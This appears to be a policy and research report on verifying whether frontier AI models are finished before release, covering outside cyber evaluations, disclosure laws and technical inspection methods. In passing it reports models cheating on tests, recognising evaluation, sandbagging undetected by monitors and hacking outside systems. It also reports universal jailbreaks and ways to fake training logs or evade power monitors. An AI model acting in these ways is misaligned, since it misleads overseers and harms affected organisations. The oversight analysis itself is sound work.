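OpenAI reasons similarly about closely related products. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more computing power on each answer. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, but OpenAI tests Pro separately where the setting could change the risk.

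When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the model passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The capability results are therefore good evidence about the model OpenAI released, but the jailbreak result is evidence only about safeguards that OpenAI had since replaced.

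Repeated rounds of testing help, but they don't prove that the last version is secure. According to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further searching to find similar ones.

A fixed window for testing makes the choice harder. Suppose the government's 30 days with Kestrel begin on 2 May, and Northmoor delays its release until 1 June to allow for them. If officials find the trick on day 10 and receive B on day 19, the remaining 11 days may be enough to repeat the tests of safeguards and conduct. If they find the trick on 25 May instead, the same nine days of work would mean B arrives on 3 June, two days after the planned release.

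Northmoor could delay the launch again, release B without an outside test, or release A and try to block the trick with a better filter. The filter would probably be quickest and would keep most of the officials' results valid, so a tight deadline encourages that choice even when retraining would fix the fault better. It is unclear whether a new checkpoint would restart the government's review period.

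Officials could reduce the problem by splitting the window, perhaps using the first 20 days to measure capability on an unfinished version and the last 10 to test the safeguards on the release candidate. That would work only if Northmoor gave them an early checkpoint, and the White House reportedly told companies in August that it did not want early checkpoints.

### Why testers can underestimate a model

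Testers rarely have enough time. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, but the median run took 42.6 hours, more than half of the three days Apollo had for its whole study of Astra. Testers can do several runs at once, but they also need time to read the results and try other approaches. OpenAI has more resources than these testers. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

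Testers may also fail to bring out what a model can do, which researchers call weak elicitation. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and organises its work. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most scores also vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint and test run.

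The effect may have mattered for Astra's Critical rating, which depends on attacks against hardened targets. Irregular saw no such attacks succeed. Attacks did succeed in OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests, where Astra had up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants and used very high reasoning effort. Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened", but someone who saw only Irregular's results might have concluded that Astra fell short of Critical.

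AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Unless OpenAI had improved GPT-6 Astra since its launch, that model had been on sale for almost three months before the public learned that it could get through Zero Energy. AISI regards these results as a minimum.

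The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Cheating can inflate scores. In July, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests by doing something that wasn't allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Testers who don't read the transcripts may credit a model with a skill it never used.

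A model's conduct is harder to judge when the model recognises that it is being tested. In Apollo's study, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, and in 51% at the highest effort. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 28%. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence in either direction.

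OpenAI tried to correct for this in a simulation of its own staff's coding work. After it excluded tasks where either Astra or Sol had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But excluding those tasks doesn't account for suspicions that a model didn't write down.

A model could also score badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, and that OpenAI's monitors could not reliably detect it. There is no sign that Astra did it unprompted in its capability tests. But deliberate underperformance, short deadlines and poor harnesses can all lower a score, so a low score before release is weak evidence that a model was unfinished.

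## What disclosure laws and public traces reveal

The outside tests of Astra would have been more conclusive if anyone had dated the checkpoints. Without those dates, an outsider can turn to records that companies must produce by law and to traces they leave in public, sometimes by accident. The legal records contain the least information about the period that matters most here, after a model is complete and before anyone can buy it.

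### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in training than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that today's frontier models pass easily. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company has to notify the Commission "when developing" such a model. Under the Act, the notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will.

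The Commission should therefore know early on that a large model is coming. It won't necessarily know when the model is complete, because nothing in the Act depends on that. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's guidelines as saying that a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the same company does to the model afterwards belongs to the same life cycle and never creates a new model. So a company could finish one version, hold it back, and start more RL on the same base for the next version, and the Commission would still count both versions as one model.

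It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Read literally, that would free a company from every duty until launch, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify during development. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the usual answer that once a model qualifies, the duties covering its whole life cycle apply from the start of pretraining. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that a company uses heavily itself and says it has no plans to sell. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

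Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories promise quick evaluations at "trigger points" during development, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of training. They must do a full risk assessment only before the model goes on the EU market and after certain later changes. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that, before the model goes on the market, they must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. So the AI Office probably learns that a nearly complete model exists shortly before its European launch.

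Officials may learn something even earlier, because each signatory has to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework. For most serious risks, the framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. Officials could have used such an estimate to predict roughly when a model like Astra would arrive. But the estimate can be a range of dates, and under the Code, anything a company submits about its future plans is subject to change.

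The public sees almost none of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU approach, in which companies report to regulators. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the main document the EU makes companies publish is a summary of training content, due when the model goes on the market. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies was due to begin a year later.

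### California's SB 53

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) treats a company as a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that will use more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later reinforcement learning and other changes. But the company doesn't have to publish anything about that model until it "deploys" the model, or makes it available to a third party for use.

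Giving a model to somebody mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so AISI or Apollo could have a finished model for months without the public hearing of it. A bank that gets early access to check its own software is probably a user, so a limited release to partners should trigger a report even if the general public has to wait. That fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 on the day about 20 organisations got the model, and Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview although it never put that model on general sale.

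A system card satisfies the law if it covers the required points, which include the release date, the intended uses, the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the company to say when training ended or which checkpoint the evaluators had, so OpenAI could leave the date of Astra's final weights out of the card without breaking this part of the law.

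SB 53 does cover internal use. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models. An earlier version would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis of the bill (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The final version keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public-records requests.

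The summaries may also arrive too late. By default, a company files one every three months, though it can propose a different schedule. If the filing dates are unrelated to the launch, the chance that one falls within a gap as short as Astra's 27 days is only about 30%. For the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its system card came out, the chance is a little under half. In many cases, the state would receive its confidential summary after the company had announced the model publicly.

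The rule against false statements is more promising. It bars a company from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Claiming to have stopped training for safety reasons when training had continued would very likely break this rule. Calling a finished model "in development" probably wouldn't, because the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

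The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, a successful bluff was worth $100 million to the company. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter that company even if it were certain to be caught. The lawsuit might, since it would damage the company's reputation and could force it to produce internal records.

Employees could also expose a bluff. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An engineer who only runs training jobs may not qualify for this protection, though older California whistleblower protections might apply. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public would probably learn of one only if the state took action.

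California's SB 53 covers little of an AI company's internal work. It didn't require OpenAI to report that its models had hacked Hugging Face in July, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. All but one of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the other covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover incidents like July's, but developers still wouldn't have to report a model that completed training without attacking anyone.

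California may go further than its present law. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state unveiled recommendations for new legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the present law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies check what they say. The checking is still the weaker part, and the report calls for California to strengthen it. The federal government could weaken such state laws, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at a single national policy.

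### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was not yet in force in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law, including the definition of deployment and the confidential summaries about internal use. The summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office must agree to any change in their three-month schedule, whereas in California the company simply informs the state.

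New York's law also imposes a duty that begins with development, since a large company may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its models, and the company normally renews it only every two years. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will only confirm the already known fact that companies like OpenAI develop frontier models.

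Illinois has passed a similar law that also begins to take effect on 1 January 2027, with audits starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits might eventually let someone outside the company see internal records.

On 10 May, Northmoor had frozen Kestrel's weights but was still working on the filter. Under these laws, the European Commission would already have known for months that Northmoor was training a large model, and California might have had a confidential summary. The public would have had only Northmoor's own announcement.

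| Duty | What starts it | Who sees the result | Would it expose a complete, unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | training, or plans for training, above the threshold | the Commission | it shows that a large model is coming, but not that it is complete |
| EU Model Report, under the Code | an approaching launch in the EU | the AI Office | probably, but only to the AI Office |
| Transparency report in California, and in New York from 2027 | release to outside users | everyone | no |
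| Internal-use summary in California, and in New York from 2027 | the company's own assessment of the risk | a state office | perhaps, but only to that office and up to three months late |
| New York disclosure statement, from 2027 | developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | a state office, with a public list of companies | no |

Review under Executive Order 14409 may tell federal officials more than any of these, but it is voluntary and mostly secret.

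### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company now has to publish regular financial reports. The events it must report within days include a major acquisition or the departure of its chief executive, but not the completion of an AI model.

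American securities law doesn't require a listed company to reveal everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5, the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. If Anthropic completed a model and said nothing, it would usually be within its rights. It would be at greater legal risk if it told investors the model was months from completion while its staff were using the final version every day.

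Even then, investors would have to show that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor, that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. That would be hard with a phrase like "in development", which is true in some ordinary sense of almost any model before launch, and easier with a claim that gives a specific date.

Amodei's essay of 30 November contains both a forecast and factual claims. His plan to begin pretraining in January is a forecast, and the law largely protects a listed company's forecasts if they come with adequate warnings. His statement that Anthropic had not yet begun was a factual claim about the present, and the original November date was a factual claim about the company's plans. If a judge allowed a lawsuit over either factual claim to proceed, the investors' lawyers could demand the schedules and emails that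 would show whether it was true. Those records would be far better evidence than anything outsiders have now, but they would probably arrive years later.

A stock market listing doesn't make a company volunteer bad news about its models. Google, whose parent company has been publicly traded since 2004, disclosed only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May, and it did so after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, KTVU reports. The break-ins happened during a security test and may well have been too minor to affect the share price. Securities law protects investors, who often need different information from what the public needs to know about safety.

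### Wording, release dates and system cards

A company's choice of words is the first clue most people get, though a limited one. It is most informative when it refers to a decision the company has already made. Altman's remark about "the open access launch we were planning on" showed that GPT-5.6 was ready. Likewise, when OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, the launch was two days away. The August phrase "further development of this model" suggests that Astra was unfinished, but people at AI companies often use "development" for everything that happens before launch, including weeks of work on filters.

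The gap between an announcement and the release is better evidence, because a company can't choose it as freely. Astra's 27-day gap suggests that most of its training was over when OpenAI announced it. A long gap is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI took seven months to release GPT-4 after pretraining it.

A short gap also has an innocent explanation, because the last stages of training can be quick. Northmoor gave Kestrel twelve days of safety training, which changed the model in the respects that worried its testers. Nobody can measure the gap until the model is released, so on the day of the announcement it can't help journalists and officials decide whether to believe the company.

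System cards sometimes include dates, the most useful of which concern internal use. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, for example, shows that staff had a usable version by 24 February. But Anthropic changed the model after that, so the version that partners later received was not finished on that date.

Other dates turn up by chance. The name of OpenAI's newer test of browser flaws includes "June–August 2026", which implies that OpenAI put the final set together no earlier than August, so Astra must have taken the complete test in August or later. The checkpoint that took it could be older, because a company can give a new test to a model it finished months ago.

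### Training-data cutoffs

Developers usually state the date at which a model's knowledge ends, and users can check it roughly by asking the model about recent events. For Astra the date is 30 April 2026, but training may have continued well past it.

The date a model's training data ends is a poor guide to when the model was finished. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, eleven months before OpenAI finished training it and a year and a half before its release.

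An old data cutoff doesn't necessarily mean a model was held back, because companies prepare their data before they use it and a large run then takes months. RL and safety training may also teach a model about more recent events, so it can seem to know things from after its official cutoff. The cutoff does give an earliest date for the end of pretraining, since a company can't finish pretraining on data from April before April, but it doesn't give a latest date.

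### Leaderboards, partners and leaks

Some public websites let users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers sometimes enter an unreleased model under a false name. In late April 2024 a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the best known of these sites, then called Chatbot Arena. Two similar models followed in early May. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, and one of its researchers confirmed that a version of the model had been on the site under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

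In that case, people who guessed that a new model was nearly ready were right. But companies also use these sites to choose between candidates, most of which they never release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4. An unnamed model on a leaderboard shows that a company has a model that works well enough to test in public. It may be the next product, a rejected candidate, or an experiment that helped the company decide how to train later models.

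Partner access is stronger evidence, because a business that builds on a model needs it to behave much the same from week to week. Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley were already building with GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023, which would have been hard if its capabilities had still been far from final. But OpenAI was still working on the model's behaviour, so the partners' access didn't show that the weights were frozen. A company may also want partners because its model is unfinished and their complaints can guide the remaining work.

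Leaks can be the most convincing trace and also the most misleading. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a capable language model under the name Miqu. People who ran it noticed that it resembled the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and some suspected it was an unreleased flagship. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and its pretraining had finished the previous September.

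The leak was real and the file was complete, so outsiders were right that Mistral had a finished model it hadn't released to the public, though they would have been wrong to conclude that Mistral planned to release it next. A leaked name, document or internal schedule is weaker evidence than a leaked model, because plans change and leakers may have reasons for presenting information in a certain way.

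### Satellite images and electricity

Outsiders can observe data centres from above. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how much computing power the largest sites will have and when. Thermal images published by the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed more than 30 gas turbines running at xAI's site in Memphis.

These methods work well for questions about size. A company can't easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city, and if it opens one, it can train larger models than before. The methods are little help in telling whether a particular model is complete, because a data centre stays busy whichever model it trains or serves.

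Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. When all of them are working, the site draws 150 megawatts. The company then announces a pause in RL on its newest model. Chips lose value every month even when unused, so managers are unlikely to leave them idle. They might use them to serve customers, run tests, or start training the next model, as Northmoor did with Kestrel 2. In each case the site still draws close to 150 megawatts.

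A sudden and lasting drop in power use would at least be consistent with a real halt. But it could also mean that engineers were replacing chips, the cooling had failed, or the electricity company had asked large customers to cut their use during a heatwave. If the company had moved the work to another site, an observer who watched only the first site would mistake the move for a halt.

More detailed power readings might distinguish some kinds of work. In a large pretraining run, tens of thousands of chips start and stop together. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that this could make a data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Operators try to smooth out these swings because they are bad for the grid. Power use from serving customers tends to rise and fall with the hours people are awake. RL is harder to identify because the model spends much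 of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like serving. A satellite that passes overhead once or twice a day can't record changes that last for seconds. The readings would have to come from the company or its electricity supplier, and even perfect readings wouldn't identify the model.

### Putting the clues together

None of these traces is decisive, but several weak clues together can make a fairly strong case. To combine them using Bayes' rule, you divide how likely each clue would be if the model were finished by how likely it would be if the model were still in development, then multiply your odds that the model is finished by each result.

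In this example, a company announces a slowdown, and you start with even odds that its model is finished. "Finished" here means that training was complete or nearly so on the day of the announcement, which allows for a few last days of safety training. Three clues then emerge. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has counted enough cases to measure them.

| Clue | Chance if finished | Chance if in development | Ratio |
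|---|---|---|---|
| The company names outside testers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| It releases the model within four weeks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| It announces continued safety training | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

The third clue counts slightly against a finished model, because safety training changes the weights. Multiplying everything gives

1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 5.6

The odds are now 5.6 to 1 that the model was finished, which is a probability of 5.6 ÷ 6.6, or about 85%.

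Most of that comes from the release date. Without it, the other two clues give odds of 1.4 to 1, or 58%. An attentive outsider would have roughly those odds before the launch, even if the company had already named its testers.

The calculation also assumes that, once you know whether the model was finished, learning one clue doesn't change how much you expect another. This is false for the first two clues. A company that launches a frontier model publishes a system card with it, and California requires the card to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. So a company that releases within four weeks will probably name its testers, whether or not the model was finished at the start.

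Suppose that among companies that release within four weeks, 95% of those with a finished model and 90% of those with a model still in development name their testers. (The original 0.9 and 0.5 can still be right overall if the figures for slower companies are 70% and 40%.) Once you know about the quick release, naming testers multiplies the odds that the model was finished by only 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06, instead of 1.8. The odds fall from 5.6 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and the probability falls from 85% to 77%. Without the evidence about testers, the probability would be 76%.

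The safety training and the release date could also overlap as evidence, since a company about to launch an unfinished model has good reason to spend its last weeks on safety training. More generally, all three clues come from the same company, which decides what to announce and when. A company that wanted to look careful could name testers and advertise its safety training in the same post, and a reader who counted these as separate evidence would be giving it credit twice.

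The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially thought the model was three times as likely to be in development as held back for review would end up at 65% on the original figures, instead of 85%.

The figure most likely to go out of date is the 0.2 chance that a company could take a model still in development and release it within four weeks. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem eight days after the company began training the model they ran on. If training keeps getting faster, a quick release will become weaker evidence that a model was already finished. Raising the 0.2 to 0.4, with the other figures unchanged, lowers the probability that the model was already finished from 85% to 74%.

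## What inspection with the company's cooperation could prove

An outsider can at best conclude from release dates and system cards that a model was probably finished. A company that wanted to be believed could let an inspector in. The inspector would need little more than a fingerprint of the checkpoint to establish the model's state on a given date. Finding out what the company did to the model afterwards would require a record of the training, and finding out what else the company trained would require accounting for all its chips. Fingerprinting takes little effort and needs no new technology, but nobody has yet shown that it's possible to account for all of a large company's chips.

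### Fixing the model's state on a date

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. An inspector can therefore record which checkpoint a company had on a certain day without revealing anything about it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. For Kestrel, the invented model, it would work like this:

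1. On 2 May, when Northmoor freezes its release candidate, the institute testing Kestrel picks a long random number and keeps it secret.
2. On Northmoor's computers, the institute's program joins the number to the file of weights and hashes the two together.
3. The institute publishes the hash with the date.
4. On 28 May, when Northmoor releases Kestrel, the institute hashes the weights on the servers that answer customers, using the same random number.
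5. It compares the two hashes and announces whether they match.

The random number keeps the published hashes from leaking information about Kestrel. If Northmoor published a plain hash every week, a rival could tell from two identical hashes that Kestrel hadn't changed, and anyone with a stolen copy could confirm that it was genuine. Using a new random number for each commitment makes the published hashes look unrelated.

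A match would show that the weights on the servers on 28 May were the ones Northmoor had on 2 May. If somebody had done this with Astra on 7 August and 3 September, a match would have proved that OpenAI had its final weights before it announced the slowdown. It would not have shown when training ended, which could have been weeks earlier, or whether the filters and monitors were ready.

A mismatch between hashes shows that something changed, but not what or how much. Altering one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash. So does converting the weights to a more compact number format, which companies do to make a model cheaper to run and which may barely affect its answers. Comparing hashes can't distinguish either change from a month of reinforcement learning.

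The inspector needs both checkpoints to find out how much the model changed. Northmoor can keep the old one sealed on its own computers, and the hash prevents it from substituting a weaker one later. If a dispute arises, the inspector opens the old file and runs the same tests on both versions, which is the comparison missing for Astra.

A hash commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the company's newest checkpoint. A company that wanted to seem further behind could commit to last month's instead. The inspector also has to confirm that the hashed file is the model it tested, which it could do by running the file on a machine it controls and comparing the answers with those from the test.

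A company could also sign a statement about how it made the model file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes tying such statements, which would include the start and end times of training, to the hash of the resulting file. That would supply the date missing from Astra's system card. A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false.

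Newer cryptography lets a company prove a test score without showing anybody the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the company commit to its checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test, so it can't tune the model to the questions. The company then returns a score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. For the main operations in a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds to make and less than half a second to check. Frontier models are far larger, and the method suits short tests, such as how well a model predicts a passage of text. Nobody has shown that it could handle anything like Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser.

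### Checking what training did next

Training consists of many small updates, and in its simplest form each one follows the same rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is calculated from a batch of data and points in the direction that would increase the model's error fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Anyone with the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat an update and check whether it produces the new weights.

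Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into an inspection method. The company saves checkpoints at intervals during training and logs which data it used and in what order. The inspector picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved at the end. They designed the method to settle who owns a stolen model and to check work done on other people's computers, but the log also records the model's history.

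Researchers have found ways to fake a log that passes the check using less computing than real training, as *SciCheck* (2026) notes. Jia and colleagues had earlier argued that faking one would take at least as much. The check also has to tolerate some mismatch, because small differences between chips mean that two honest runs of the same training don't end with exactly the same weights. *OVIG* (2026) adds that exact repetition is hard in training software built for speed. Any tolerance wide enough to accept honest runs leaves some room for faked logs.

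Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested a way to stop companies from leaving things out. At random moments, chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory. An inspector could later demand a "training transcript" for each saved hash, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that led to it. A company that had trained a model in secret would have hashes it couldn't explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), chip records might in principle show whether a company had used RL on a model, which is much of what outsiders want to know about Astra in August.

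Repeating a training run takes a lot of computing, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test that needs less. Choi and colleagues found that a model does unusually well on data it has just trained on, and that the effect fades as training continues. If a company says it used certain data between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should have improved more on those data than on text it has never seen. In experiments with GPT-2 and other small models, their methods caught many kinds of false transcript and added as little as 1.3% to the computing used in training. They don't claim that the methods can withstand every attack, and the methods will almost certainly miss a transcript that is wrong about only a few pieces of data. The inspector also has to see both the data and the weights.

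*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that offers more privacy. It takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed chain of records, and repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they are genuine. If a company fakes *k* updates and a repeat always exposes a fake, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. The fingerprints provide a further check, but a long run of fake updates is still much easier to catch than a short one.

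On a model with two billion weights, the largest tested, the software slowed training by up to 19% and used up to 11% more memory. A 60-day run could take about 11 days longer, which is a long delay for a company that considers six weeks a serious sacrifice. The system also assumes that the company can't tamper with the program that signs the records, which is a strong assumption when the company's own models are expert at finding flaws in software.

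A full cryptographic proof of training would remove the need for such assumptions, but it is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each update of a small image-recognition model. At that rate, 10,000 updates would take about 104 days.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on training whose data exist beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own data by attempting tasks, so a log would have to include the attempts and their scores. An inspector could repeat the updates from the recorded attempts, but the model might act differently if it tried the tasks again.

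A log of this kind for Astra would show whether OpenAI spent August teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or making it better at coding. It would also contain the tasks, graders and data that rivals most want. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating the training in a data centre that both sides trust, but protecting those secrets would then depend on that data centre's security.

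A log can also support a company's claim that it paused training. If hashes made with the same random number at the beginning and end of a fortnight match, and the transcript shows no updates in between, then that line of training did not advance. But the company could have copied the checkpoint on the first day and continued training the copy on other chips.

### Accounting for all the chips

To rule that out, the company has to show what all its chips were doing. Suppose Northmoor has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Shavit's figure for Nvidia's H100. In practice they achieve 40% of that. During the 14-day pause in Kestrel's RL they perform

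100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 14 × 86,400 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Northmoor gives the inspector convincing records for 95% of this work. The unexplained 5%, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations over two weeks, is almost enough to train PaLM, Google's largest language model in 2022, from scratch. Shavit puts PaLM's training at 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations. To bring the unexplained part below the 3.14 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, Northmoor would have to explain more than 99.3% of its computing.

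Neither model would be impressive by today's standards. The greater worry is that Northmoor could use the unexplained operations for more RL on a model it already has, which would require no new pretraining.

Small errors in the records matter too. If the chips ran at 42% of full speed instead of the 40% Northmoor reported, they did 5% more work than the records show, which is as large as the gap. An honest company could easily make that mistake, so the inspector has to measure the work as well as count the chips.

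The count also has to include chips at other sites and chips the company rents. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory and inspecting a random sample of them. He calculated that, for a company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to make nearly 3,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run on PaLM's scale within a month. For runs about 50 times larger, 60 inspections would be enough. The method is therefore least effective at detecting a few weeks of RL and most effective for enormous runs, which are already the hardest to hide.

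An inspector could instead use sensors to tell training, which has a regular rhythm, from inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the electric current going into a single chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. That method works only if the company can't falsify the readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current to a chip doing work that the company had declared, then looked for anything different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter on a whole site.

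| Study | What it measures | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current into one chip | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and other work apart | 48% to 88% detected for the hardest disguise, according to Kimpson, and at least 98% with a second test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | the chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
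| Kimpson | current into one chip, compared with declared work | at least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged | all 188 hidden episodes detected in a day-long test |
| Kimpson and colleagues | power use of a simulated site | at least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% detected within a day for the best disguise |

These are good results, but they don't transfer easily to a large company. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. If that rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they could watch only a sample of the chips. The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. If the company trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong.

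A meter on the whole site is more practical, and the best way Kimpson and colleagues found to hide training from it nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard. But some other kinds of regular work also set off the detector. It looks for one run that dominates the site, and it detected runs using as little as 20% of the power for AI work. The simulation treats small training jobs that use 5% in total as normal background, so Northmoor's unexplained 5% could be mistaken for such jobs.

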